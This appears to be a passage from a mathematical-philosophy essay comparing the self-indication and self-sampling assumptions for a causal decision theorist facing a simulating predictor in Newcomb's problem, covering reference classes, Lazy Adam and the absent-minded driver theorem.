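That protection weakens as N grows. The table compares the three rules at Newcomb's stakes. The last two columns give the probability of one-boxing she must assign to each of the other simulations before one-boxing becomes the better choice for her.

| Simulations | q | Random draw: advantage of one-boxing | Unanimity: p must exceed | Majority: p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
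| 3 | 0.75 | $249,750 | 0.018 | 0.00017 |
| 11 | 0.917 | $83,250 | 0.394 | 0.054 |
| 101 | 0.990 | $9,794 | 0.891 | 0.297 |

With 101 simulations and a majority rule, she is 99 per cent confident that she is simulated. Yet if she expects each of the others to one-box with a probability of 0.25, she takes both boxes, because a tie among the other hundred is too unlikely to justify giving up $1,000 if she is real. Under majority rule, one-boxing also stops being better when p exceeds one minus the figure in the table. The best policy with 101 simulations is therefore to one-box only about 70 per cent of the time. Most of the simulations would still almost always one-box, so the predictor would fill the box nearly every time and be wrong about her about 30 per cent of the time.

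Errors by the predictor can help her. Suppose he runs three simulations and misrecords each simulated choice, independently, 0.1 per cent of the time. Even if every instance intends to two-box, there is about a 0.2 per cent chance that his records of the other two simulations disagree. One-boxing is then better by about $1,250, so always two-boxing is no longer ratifiable. The same calculation applies if every instance intends to one-box, so always one-boxing becomes ratifiable. With three simulations, an error rate of about 0.017 per cent is enough for this, but with eleven the rate has to exceed about 5.6 per cent. Some error of this kind is likely, since Neal's predictor runs several simulations because each is unreliable.

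### Exact copies

The opposite case is a predictor whose simulations are deterministic and identical. Neal remarks that running several of them makes no sense, since they all do the same thing. But if a predictor ran three and took the majority, a causal reasoner would do worse than with one. If she is a simulation, the other two always agree with each other, so her choice can never change the majority, and two-boxing is better by $250 whatever she expects them to do. Since no instance can randomize separately, she also can't use the policy of one-boxing with probability 0.999833. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the ratifiability version of CDT works badly when agents can't randomize.

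This assumes that three identical runs are three people. If they are one mind computed three times, its decision determines all three votes. The chooser then has probability 1/2 of being that mind, and one-boxing is better by $499,500, just as it is with one simulation. Neal raises the question for AI participants, asking whether a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors would contain two conscious beings or one, and leaves it open. So a chooser may know how many times the predictor runs the program and still not know N.

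### Twins who act like a majority

Majority voting can also describe a dependence that involves no actual simulation. In the twins' dilemma from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea chooses once and Theodora chooses twice. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of Dorothea, with Theodora following the majority 5/6 of the time and otherwise doing the opposite. With six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, q = 6/7, again under either SIA or SSA.

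If Dorothea always cooperates, all her simulations cooperate, so none of them is pivotal. Cooperating then gains her nothing if she is a simulation and lowers her utility by 2 if she is real, an expected loss of 2/7. So always cooperating is not ratifiable, but always defecting is. In this game, each of these policies is worth about 2.08 to her, while the best policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, is worth about 2.19.

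Numbers of simulations other than three would also fit Theodora's behaviour. Dorothea could suppose that Theodora runs a fourth simulation of each choice and ignores it. Her credence in being a simulation would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but a simulated Dorothea would have a one-in-four chance of being ignored. Cooper and colleagues prove that these changes offset each other exactly, so every simulation model of the same dependence makes the same policies ratifiable.

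## What if the number of simulations is uncertain?

Neal assumes that the chooser knows the predictor simulates her, and sets aside the case in which she only suspects it. Most choosers would only suspect it, since the predictor may simulate some people and guess about others, or keep his method secret. Even a chooser who knows exactly what the predictor's computer does may doubt that a simulation is conscious, or wonder whether three identical runs make three minds or one. The worlds she thinks possible then contain different numbers of people in her situation, so SIA and narrow SSA give her different probabilities of being simulated.

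### Two formulas

Now suppose the chooser is unsure of the number of simulations, N, and let P(n) be her prior probability that N = n. A world with n simulations contains n + 1 people in her situation, one of whom is real.

Under SIA, that world gets a weight of P(n) × (n + 1). The simulated people in it account for P(n) × n of the weight, and the real chooser accounts for P(n). Adding up over all the worlds, the simulated positions have a total weight of E[N], the expected number of simulations, and the real positions have a total weight of 1. So

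SIA: q = E[N]/(1 + E[N]).

Under narrow SSA, the world keeps its prior probability P(n), and a fraction n/(n + 1) of that goes to the simulated positions. So

narrow SSA: q = E[N/(N + 1)].

A chooser who uses SIA averages the number of simulated people across the possible worlds and then works out what proportion of people are simulated, while one who uses narrow SSA works out the proportion in each world and then averages. If three identical runs are equally likely to be one mind or three, E[N] is 2 and SIA gives q = 2/3. Narrow SSA gives the average of 1/2 and 3/4, which is 5/8.

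When the number of simulations, N, is uncertain, SIA and narrow SSA can give very different values for q, the probability that you are a simulation. Suppose the predictor runs 1,000 simulations with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise runs none. E[N] is 10, so SIA gives q = 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Narrow SSA gives 0.01 × 1,000/1,001, or just under 1 per cent.

SSA's figure is never the larger one. The proportion of simulated people, n/(n + 1), rises from 0 to 1/2 with the first simulation, to 2/3 with the second and to 3/4 with the third. Each simulation adds less than the one before, so the function is concave, and the average value of a concave function is never greater than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The size of the gap can be worked out directly. Write m for E[N] and compare n/(n + 1) with the straight line that touches the curve at m, which is m/(m + 1)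 + (n − m)/(m + 1)². The line lies above the curve by

(n − m)²/((m + 1)² × (n + 1)).

Now average over n. The term (n − m) averages to zero, so the line averages to m/(m + 1), which is SIA's credence. The curve averages to SSA's credence. Therefore

SIA's q − narrow SSA's q = E[(N − m)²/(N + 1)]/(m + 1)².

The gap is never negative, because a square is never negative. It is zero only if N equals m with probability 1, meaning the chooser is certain how many simulations there are. For the three runs that may be one mind or three, the formula gives 0.375/9 = 1/24, which matches 2/3 − 5/8.

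Unlike SIA, narrow SSA also keeps q below the probability that the predictor runs any simulations. A world without simulations contributes nothing to q, and any other world contributes less than its prior probability.

### A predictor who is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the predictor tosses a coin and simulates the chooser once on tails and not at all on heads. E[N] is 1/2, so a thirder, who uses SIA, sets q to (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. A halfer, who uses narrow SSA, sets q to the average of 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4.

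With Newcomb's payoffs, the thirder expects to gain $333,333 − $667 = $332,667 (to the nearest dollar) by taking one box, and the halfer expects to gain $250,000 − $750 = $249,250.

They also disagree about the coin. The thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3, and the halfer leaves it at 1/2. Suppose someone they trust tells each of them that she is the real chooser. The thirder rules out one of her three equally likely positions, and her probability for tails returns to 1/2. The halfer rules out a position she gave probability 1/4, and her probability for heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. She now thinks the predictor probably didn't simulate her, although he decided by tossing a fair coin and the real chooser was going to be there either way.

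Armstrong describes the same clash in the Sleeping Beauty problem. It seems right that Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, and also 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. She can't do both under the usual rule for updating probabilities. Halfers give up the second judgement, and thirders give up the first.

### Where the verdicts part

To find where they choose differently, suppose that with probability s the predictor simulates the chooser N times, and one of those simulations, drawn at random, determines his forecast. With probability 1 − s he runs no simulations and fills the box in some way that doesn't depend on her choice. N is now the fixed number of simulations he runs if he runs any.

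Under SIA, the simulated positions have a weight of sN against 1 for the real ones, so q = sN/(1 + sN). A simulated choice determines the forecast with probability 1/N. The advantage of one-boxing is then

q × M/N − (1 − q) × K = (sM − K)/(1 + sN).

N appears only in the denominator, so it affects the size of the advantage but not its sign. However many simulations the predictor might run, the chooser takes one box whenever s exceeds K/M, which is 0.1 per cent at Newcomb's stakes. The ex ante threshold is the same, because a policy of one-boxing gains M with probability s and gives up K for certain, and so is better exactly when sM exceeds K.

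Under narrow SSA, q = sN/(N + 1), and the advantage is

(s × (M + KN) − K × (N + 1))/(N + 1).

This is positive only when s exceeds K(N + 1)/(M + KN), which rises with N. The last two columns of the table give the advantage of one-boxing when s is 5 per cent.

| Simulations, if any | SIA: s must exceed | Narrow SSA: s must exceed | SIA: advantage at s = 5% | Narrow SSA: advantage at s = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
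| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | $46,667 | $24,025 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09% | $32,667 | $3,591 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.2% | $8,167 | −$455 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% | $961 | −$900 |

Each extra simulation makes every simulated choice less likely to count. Under SIA the weight on being simulated grows in proportion to N, which offsets this exactly. Under narrow SSA almost nothing offsets it, because q, the probability of being simulated, can't exceed 5 per cent however large N becomes. With 1,000 simulations, a halfer has just under a 5 per cent chance of being simulated and, if she is, a one in a thousand chance of determining what goes into the box. Her expected gain from one-boxing is therefore about $50, against an expected loss of about $950 from the possibility that she is real.

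By the ex ante standard, the halfer is making a mistake in the last two rows of the table, where she two-boxes. At s = 5 per cent, a policy of one-boxing is worth $50,000 − $1,000 = $49,000 more than a policy of two-boxing for every N in the table. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows more generally that in "additive" problems, roughly those where the payoffs of separate choices add up, a causal reasoner who is a thirder always maximises her overall expected payout, while one who is a halfer sometimes doesn't.

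If the predictor fills the box by a fair coin toss whenever he doesn't simulate, his accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2. SIA's threshold of 0.1 per cent then corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005, which is also where an evidential reasoner starts to one-box. So the causal thirder and the evidential reasoner agree about every predictor of this kind. The causal halfer agrees with them about the 75-per-cent predictor if he runs one simulation on tails, but she switches to taking both boxes at 998 simulations. If the predictor runs 1,000 and picks one at random, she takes both boxes for an expected gain of one dollar, even though he is still right 75 per cent of the time and a policy of one-boxing is still worth $750,000 against $251,000 for two-boxing.

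A broader reference class would move SSA's thresholds towards SIA's. One could also object that narrow SSA isn't at fault here, because a halfer needn't be a causal decision theorist. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, argues along these lines. It discusses the argument that Beauty is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees her a loss, and cites the philosopher Briggs's comment that she is vulnerable only if she is both a halfer and a causal decision theorist. It replies that CDT is the wrong theory for the Sleeping Beauty problem. A halfer who reasons evidentially knows that she will make the same decision on both days.

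That combination also gives the ex ante threshold of 0.1 per cent here, for every N. An evidential halfer expects every instance of her to choose as she does, so one-boxing gains her M if the predictor simulates, which has probability s, and costs her K. Armstrong remarks that an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally decides as a causal reasoner who uses SIA does, so her actions can't reveal which pair she holds. But the reply doesn't help a chooser who wants to one-box and remain a causal decision theorist, because it requires her to give up causal decision theory.

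### What the thirder has to believe

SIA produces these verdicts by changing what she believes about the predictor. If s is 5 per cent and he runs 1,000 simulations whenever he simulates, her probability that he simulates rises from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent just because she learns that she is in the game. If he later publishes his records and they show that 5 per cent of games involved simulations, she will have been wrong in 95 per cent of the games, though right in about 98 per cent of the positions from which someone like her made the judgement.

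Bostrom invented the presumptuous philosopher to make this reasoning look absurd. In Armstrong's retelling, physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher tells them that SIA has already settled the matter and offers to bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. The thirder facing the predictor reasons the same way on a smaller scale.

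At least under a random draw, being almost sure that she is simulated affects her choice less than one might expect. She is also almost sure that another simulation will determine the forecast, so on balance one-boxing is worth only $961 to her. If s were 0.05 per cent and N were 100,000, she would be 98 per cent sure that she was a simulation but would still take both boxes, because s would be below K/M.

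### When one simulation can spoil the forecast

Under a unanimity rule, SIA's recommendation no longer always matches the better policy. Suppose a predictor who runs simulations fills the box only if all N of them one-box, and the chooser expects every other instance of her to one-box. Any one simulation can then lose the million by two-boxing, so a causal thirder one-boxes when sN exceeds K/M. With 100 simulations, s need only exceed 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the ex ante threshold.

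If s = 0.05 per cent, a policy of one-boxing gains $500 on average from the simulations and gives up $1,000, so two-boxing is the better policy. The thirder gives probability 4.8 per cent to being simulated, thinks that in that case a million dollars depends on her choice, and prefers one-boxing by $46,667. Always one-boxing is therefore ratifiable for her even though it is the worse policy. A halfer who expects the others to one-box would do the same only if s were above about 0.101 per cent, so here she would two-box, which is the better choice.

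Always two-boxing is ratifiable for the thirder as well, so under SIA she can follow the best policy but may not find it. These are the kind of coordination problems that additive problems exclude. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* mentions a game that Shaw designed in 2013. He argued that the thirder decides wrongly in it and the halfer rightly, whether they reason causally or evidentially.

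### A prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem with one simulation, the two rules disagree only when s is between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. They disagree over a much wider range when the stakes are closer together. In the ordinary version of the prisoner's dilemma that Cooper and colleagues adapt, a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Cooperating therefore lowers her payoff by 2 whatever her partner does, and her partner's cooperation raises it by 3 whatever she does.

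Suppose that with probability s her partner runs one simulation of her and copies its choice, and otherwise decides independently of her. If she is the simulation, cooperating raises the real player's payoff by 3. If she is real, it lowers her payoff by 2. She should therefore cooperate when 3q exceeds 2(1 − q), where q is her credence that she is the simulation, which means q is above 2/5.

- Under SIA, q = s/(1 + s), so she cooperates when s is above 2/3.
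- Under narrow SSA, q = s/2, so she cooperates when s is above 4/5.

A policy of cooperating gains 3s on average and loses 2, so the ex ante threshold for s is also 2/3. If s is 3/4, the thirder has q = 3/7 and cooperates. The halfer has q = 3/8 and defects, which leaves her 0.25 worse off on average by the ex ante standard. If the partner would run ten simulations and copy one at random, SIA's threshold stays at 2/3, but narrow SSA's rises to 22/23, or about 96 per cent.

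With one possible simulation, the thirder and the halfer disagree over the widest range of s when cooperating costs about 41 per cent of what the partner's cooperation is worth. The thirder then cooperates when s exceeds about 41 per cent, and the halfer when it exceeds about 59 per cent. So a halfer with one possible simulation will choose wrongly only in a fairly narrow range of cases. With many possible simulations, she will defect, or take both boxes, unless she is nearly certain that the other party simulates her or the benefit is far larger than the cost.

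### Infinite expected numbers

SIA's formula depends on E[N], which can be infinite even when the number of simulations is certain to be finite. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and runs 2^k simulations if that happens on toss k. This has probability 2^−k, so each possible value of k adds 2^k × 2^−k = 1 to E[N], and there are infinitely many of them.

The formula then gives infinity divided by infinity. One way to make sense of this is to cap the number of simulations and then raise the cap. If the predictor never runs more than 2^m simulations, and runs exactly 2^m when the first m − 1 tosses all land tails, then E[N] is m + 1 and SIA gives q = (m + 1)/(m + 2). This is about 0.917 with a cap of 1,024 simulations and 0.955 with a cap of about a million, and it approaches 1 as the cap rises.

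Narrow SSA still gives a well-defined credence, because N/(N + 1) is never more than 1 and so always has a finite average. The credence is 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9 + 1/17 and so on, or about 0.764, and even a cap of 1,024 barely changes it.

If one simulation drawn at random determines the forecast, both reasoners take one box under any cap, because in this game the predictor always simulates. The halfer's advantage from one-boxing stays at about $235,000, whatever the cap. The thirder's is $999,000/(m + 2), which is $83,250 with the cap at 1,024 and tends to zero as the cap rises. Without a cap, her expected gain from either choice is zero. She could still prefer one-boxing by comparing the weighted totals before dividing by 1 + E[N], since the total for one-boxing is higher by M − K under every cap. But she would then no longer be using probabilities that add up to 1.

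A slight suspicion is enough to cause the trouble. If she gives a probability of one in a million to the coin-tossing method, and is otherwise sure that the predictor runs no simulations, E[N] is still infinite. With a high enough cap, SIA makes her as confident as you like that she is simulated. (She will still take both boxes, because one in a million is below the threshold of one in a thousand.)

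The results that favour SIA don't cover such cases. Cooper and colleagues assume that every decision problem ends with probability 1, from any starting point and whatever the agents do. From this they derive that the expected number of decisions is finite, which guarantees that the SIA credences exist. Armstrong says that SIA fails when the expected number of observers is infinite, and that both principles fail when the actual number is infinite.

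Cosmologists and philosophers have met the same problem on a larger scale. Under SIA, any theory with infinitely many observers is infinitely more likely than any theory with finitely many, which *Is Many Likelier than Few?* calls one of SIA's more bizarre consequences. Bostrom's proviso excludes infinite universes from the start. The paper objects that this exclusion needs a justification, because universes of ever greater finite size seem to lead to the same result in the limit. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) suggests that the thirders' methods, with some plausible extensions, lead to a credence of 1 that the universe is infinite before anyone has made any observations.

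A defender of SIA can reply that a real predictor has a finite computer, but this reply works only if the chooser knows roughly how large the computer is. In the coin-tossing game every possible number of simulations is also finite, and the expectation diverges because each doubling of the number only halves its probability. To keep E[N] finite over such a sequence of doublings, the chooser's probabilities have to fall appreciably faster than that. A chooser who knows little about the predictor may find it hard to justify probabilities that do.

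## Does the choice of reference class matter?

The halfer who took both boxes when the predictor might run 1,000 simulations was comparing herself only with her own copies. SSA lets her choose her reference class, so she could instead include only the players of this game, all people, or every observer who will ever exist. She also has to decide whether simulated people count. These choices can change whether she takes one box or both.

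### People outside the game

Suppose that every world she considers possible also contains O outsiders, who belong to her reference class but know that they aren't playing. As before, the predictor runs N simulations with probability s and otherwise runs none. If he simulates, her class has N + 1 + O members, and N + 1 of them are in her situation. If he doesn't, it has 1 + O members, and only she is in her situation. SSA then gives

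q = [sN/(N + 1 + O)] / [s(N + 1)/(N + 1 + O) + (1 − s)/(1 + O)].

Multiplying the top and bottom by N + 1 + O simplifies this to

q = sN / [1 + sN + (1 − s)N/(1 + O)].

SIA's credence is sN/(1 + sN), so the SSA formula that counts outsiders differs from it only by the last term in the denominator. That term shrinks towards zero as the outsiders come to outnumber the simulations. When there are no outsiders (O = 0), the formula reduces to narrow SSA's sN/(N + 1).

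In the table, s = 1 per cent, N = 1,000, the payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, and the predictor bases its forecast on one simulation chosen at random.

| Outsiders in her class | q | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | −$980 |
| 10 | 9.9% | −$802 |
| 100 | 48.1% | −$39 |
| 999 | 83.4% | $668 |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | $802 |
| SIA, any number | 90.9% | $818 |

With no outsiders, everyone in her class is playing whether or not the predictor simulates, so finding herself in the game is no evidence either way. With 999 outsiders, only one in 1,000 members of the class is playing if he doesn't simulate, and about half are playing if he does. Being in the game is then strong evidence that he simulates. She switches to one box once there are more than 109 outsiders. If she includes everyone now alive in her class, her credence is practically the same as a thirder's.

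In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom found the same pattern in the Sleeping Beauty problem. He counted observer-moments, short stretches of an observer's life, instead of whole people. If Beauty's reference class contains only the awakenings she can't tell apart, her credence in heads is 1/2. If it contains all her moments in the experiment, one of three moments matches her evidence after heads and two of four after tails, so her credence is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5. As the class includes more moments from outside the experiment, her credence approaches 1/3.

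If the reference class is made up of moments, it can include outsiders from the Newcomb chooser's own life. A forty-year-old who deliberates for an hour has already been awake for more than 200,000 other hours. A class containing only moments from her own life would put q at about 91 per cent, provided that each simulation covers only the hour of deliberation.

### Simulated bystanders

That proviso matters because outsiders raise q only if the simulations don't contain outsiders too. A predictor who simulates the chooser's thoughts might also simulate her surroundings, which may include other people. If each simulation contains B conscious bystanders who belong to her class and know that they aren't choosing, the last term in the denominator becomes (1 − s)N(1 + B)/(1 + O).

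With 999 outsiders and 999 bystanders in each simulation, q falls from 83 per cent back to 1 per cent. Whenever B equals O, the formula gives sN/(N + 1), the same as narrow SSA. Players then make up the same fraction of the class, 1/(1 + O), whether or not the predictor simulates, so the fact that she is playing is no evidence that he does. A predictor who simulated everyone on her planet would therefore undo the effect of the broad class. Adding only a few bystanders to each simulation would not undo it, as long as the total number of simulated people remained far smaller than the number of outsiders.

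Bystanders don't affect a thirder's credence, because SIA counts only people in her situation. But someone who uses SSA with a broad reference class may need to know whether a simulated bystander, such as the receptionist, is conscious before she can decide how many boxes to take.

If she leaves simulations out of her reference class, q is zero and a causal reasoner takes both boxes. But she is hardly entitled to do this, because Bostrom requires every reference class to include all observer-moments one can't distinguish from one's own, and by assumption she can't distinguish hers from a simulation's.

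### Why the class drops out under SIA

Neal proved in 2006 that the class cancels if one accepts SIA as well as SSA, and his proof carries over to the predictor's game. SIA, in Bostrom's version, first multiplies each prior probability by the size of the class, which gives

- simulations: s × (N + 1 + O)
- no simulations: (1 − s) × (1 + O)

SSA then multiplies each weight by the fraction of the class that is in her situation, which is (N + 1)/(N + 1 + O) in the first case and 1/(1 + O) in the second. The class sizes cancel, leaving s(N + 1) and 1 − s. Simulated bystanders cancel in the same way.

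Neal also tests SSA without SIA by asking whether a companion with the same information, using the same principle, would reach the same conclusion. Suppose 1,001 friends wait by telephones, and the predictor connects one friend to each chooser, real or simulated. If he runs 1,000 simulations, every friend gets a call, and if he runs none, only one does. If a chooser's reference class contains only choosers, she was certain to be talking to a friend, so she keeps her probability that he simulates at 1 per cent. If a friend's reference class contains only friends, she had a 1 in 1,001 chance of a call if he doesn't simulate, so she puts the probability at 91 per cent. The two still disagree after sharing everything they know.

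Under SSA, the chooser and the friend agree on 83.5 per cent if both count choosers and friends. Neal shows that, in general, companions who use SSA alone can agree only if they share a class that includes them both. This makes the choice of class less arbitrary, but a self-sampler has to identify everyone she ought to agree with before she can form a belief. Under SIA, the chooser and the friend both say 91 per cent, even if each counts only people of her own kind.

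A self-sampler could reply that the two women have different information, since one knows she is a chooser and the other knows she is a friend. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom accepts that two people who know the same facts about the world can rationally disagree if they know different things about their own places in it.

### Can a choice of class be defended?

Neal objects that people have no good grounds for choosing one reference class over another. He says the choice has no connection to beliefs about the world and "reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything". So it shouldn't affect what anyone believes about the facts. But in the table above, adding 999 strangers to the class changes the chooser's belief about a fact, raising the probability that the predictor ran simulations from 1 per cent to 83 per cent.

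The best defence is in Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Some priors are unreasonable, but sensible people can still start from different ones, and Bostrom sees no reason why beliefs about one's own place in the world should leave less room for disagreement. He also rules out some classes.

One reference class he rules out is the minimal class, which contains only the observer-moments you can't tell apart from your own. Suppose two theories start out equally likely. On the first, two people have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white. You find that you have a black beard, which ought to favour the first theory. If all three people are in your class, its probability rises to 2/3. With the minimal class it stays at 1/2, because each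 theory guarantees that somebody observes what you observe. In a universe so large that every possible measurement result is seen by some deluded observer, a user of the minimal class could never learn anything about the universe by measuring it.

The halfer's narrow class is a minimal class whenever all the players are indistinguishable, so this counts against using it as a general rule. But she doesn't have to adopt a broad class, since Bostrom says a class slightly larger than the minimal one is enough to deal with the deluded observers. If she admits only players whose thoughts differ a little from hers, and simulating her produces such players in the same proportion as exact copies, q stays at 1 per cent.

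He also suggests that an argument is rigorous to the extent that it works with any class a reasonable person might use. The causal argument for one-boxing passes this test if the predictor certainly runs one simulation, because q is 1/2 with every class that includes the simulation. The argument fails the test if there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 simulations.

The comparison with priors doesn't fully answer Neal. People with different priors disagree about the world from the start, whereas two choosers can agree on everything about the predictor, including the 1 per cent, and start to disagree about what he did only when each notices that she is playing.

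*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also gives an argument for the broad class. It asks how likely you are to be each observer in a world, given that you exist in it. If "I" refers only to a first-person perspective, then without further information that perspective is as likely to belong to one observer as to another, and the result is SSA with a class of all observers. If "I" refers to a particular person, you were bound to be that person, and the result is the minimal class. The post treats the first reading as plausible and concedes that the second has some merit. On this account, choosing a class commits you to a view about what "I" means, so the choice can be argued about and isn't just a matter of taste.

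### When your choice changes the number of people

In the cases so far, the chooser's act doesn't affect how many people there are. When it does, SSA with a broad reference class can make people seem to control things they don't. In Bostrom's Lazy Adam story, Adam and Eve are the first two people, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given morning.

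Suppose that having a child would lead to two billion people in all. If no deer comes, SSA with a class of all people gives Adam a one in a billion probability of being among the first two. If a deer comes, only two people ever exist, so he is certain to be among the first two. The odds in favour of a deer are therefore about 100,000 to 1, and Adam can rest and wait for it.

Bostrom denies that Adam has any power over deer. Adam's resolution is a sign that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it doesn't cause the deer to come. We know that billions of people came after Adam, so we should think that if he had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have appeared. Adam can't reason this way because he doesn't know that we will exist. His reasoning from SSA is correct, but it misleads him because his position is so unusual. Bostrom still finds Adam's conclusion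 deeply counterintuitive, and cites it as one reason for letting different observer-moments use different reference classes.

A causal decision theorist has no reason to make Adam's resolution, since it doesn't cause the deer to come. But if a self-sampler broadens her class to get SIA's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, and that class includes everyone who will ever live, she must also accept Adam's expectation that the deer will come. She could avoid this by including only people who are alive now. That class contains billions of outsiders and leaves out Adam's descendants, but she would need a reason to draw the line there other than liking the results.

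Something similar can happen with a predictor. Suppose he always runs one simulation to make his forecast, and if it takes one box, he runs 1,000 more and ignores their choices. Yesterday he tossed a fair coin, and he will show the result to every instance of the chooser before she decides. She resolves to take one box if it landed heads and both if it landed tails. There are then 1,002 people in her situation after heads and 2 after tails, so under SIA her probability for heads is 1,002/1,004, or 99.8 per cent. If she had resolved to take one box either way, it would have been 50 per cent. Her resolution seems to have influenced yesterday's toss.

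SIA also produces apparent control, but in different cases from SSA. Under SSA, Adam expects the outcome that prevents many people unlike him from existing, whereas the thirder, who uses SIA, expects the outcome that creates many people like her. Narrow SSA keeps the probability of heads at 50 per cent. Bostrom's diagnosis of Adam's case also fits the thirder, because her resolution is only evidence about the coin. Her apparent control disappears once she learns that she is the real chooser. There is exactly one real chooser whichever way the coin lands, so her probability for heads returns to 50 per cent.

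The extra simulations can still affect how many boxes a causal reasoner takes. Suppose the predictor simulates with a probability of only 1 per cent and otherwise fills the box without regard to her choice. If he simulates, the first simulation settles the forecast, and he runs 999 more only if it takes one box. Her credence that she is the first simulation now depends on what she expects to do:

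| | She expects to one-box | She expects to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| SIA: advantage of one-boxing | $818 | $8,911 |
| Narrow SSA: advantage of one-boxing | −$980 | $4,005 |

The thirder takes one box whatever she expects. If the halfer expects to take one box, she thinks she is unlikely to be in the position that matters, because there are 1,000 simulations, so she prefers both boxes. If she expects to take both, there would be only one simulation, so she prefers one box. In Bostrom's meta-Newcomb problem, a causal reasoner also prefers whichever option she doesn't expect to take. A reliable second predictor tells her that the first has already filled the box if she takes one box, and will wait to see her choice if she takes both.

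If the halfer's instances can randomise independently, her only ratifiable policy is to one-box about 80 per cent of the time. On average, this earns about $1,770 less than always one-boxing. With 999 outsiders in her reference class, she would take one box whatever she expected to do.

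## Why does self-indication suit a causal reasoner?

If the predictor bases its forecast on one simulation chosen at random, a causal thirder takes one box exactly when one-boxing is the better policy, however many simulations the predictor might run. This follows from a general result about agents who can't tell their own decisions apart, which Piccione and Rubinstein proved in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) while working on a puzzle about a forgetful driver.

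### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. His house is off the second exit of the highway, and getting there is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

Suppose the driver can't randomise. If he plans to exit, he will leave at the first intersection and get 0, so he plans to continue to the motel. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. He wants to drop his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an intersection. If he decides to exit, he can infer that he would have exited earlier too, so he must be at the first intersection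 and ought to continue. But if he continues, he could again be at either intersection, and exiting looks better.

Randomising helps. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3, or about 1.333.

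Whether he still likes this plan on the road depends on what he thinks he controls. He might assume that whatever probability he picks now, he will use again at the next intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only plan he would then stick to is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth just 1.185. Or he might treat what he does at the other intersection as settled and ask only what his present act will cause, as a causal decision theorist does. He is certain to reach the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so under SIA he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. His options are then worth

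- exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

and he has no reason to depart from the plan. It is ratifiable.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought both ways of reasoning had some appeal but neither was valid in every case. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but that there is no paradox.

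### The theorem

The theorem holds for any problem in which all the instances are exact copies who follow the same policy and randomise independently: every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses SIA. The proof is short when there are two possible acts. Let p be the probability of taking act A, and let V(p) be the ex ante value of the policy. For each position i in which an instance might find herself, define

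- f(i): the expected number of times that an instance is in position i, if they all follow p
- d(i): how much better the outcome is on average if the instance there takes A instead of the other act, while all the others follow p.

Now raise p by a tiny amount ε. At each position this changes the act with probability ε, and the change matters only if an instance gets there, so the position contributes ε × f(i) × d(i) to the change in V. The probability that the act changes at two positions at once is of the order of ε², which is negligible when ε is small. So the slope of V is

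V′(p) = sum of f(i) × d(i).

A causal reasoner who uses SIA gives position i a credence of f(i)/F, where F is the sum of all the f(i), the expected total number of decisions. Her advantage from taking A is therefore

sum of (f(i)/F) × d(i) = V′(p)/F.

F is positive, so her advantage always has the same sign as the slope of V. This means she has no reason to deviate from any p that maximizes V. If that p is between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero and she is indifferent between the acts. If it is 1, the slope there can't be negative, so she has no reason to avoid A. If it is 0, the slope there can't be positive, so she has no reason to take A.

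For the driver, continuing at the first intersection is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting, and continuing at the second is worth 3 less than exiting. He reaches the first for certain and the second with probability p, so the sum weighted by these probabilities is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of 4p − 3p².

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs N simulations with probability s and follows one of them at random. Each simulated position has frequency s and effect M/N, and the real position has frequency 1 and effect −K. Multiplying each frequency by its effect and adding the results gives N × s × M/N − K = sM − K, so N cancels. Dividing by F = 1 + sN gives the thirder's advantage worked out earlier, (sM − K)/(1 + sN). Neal's majority vote among three simulations is another case of the theorem, with F = 4.

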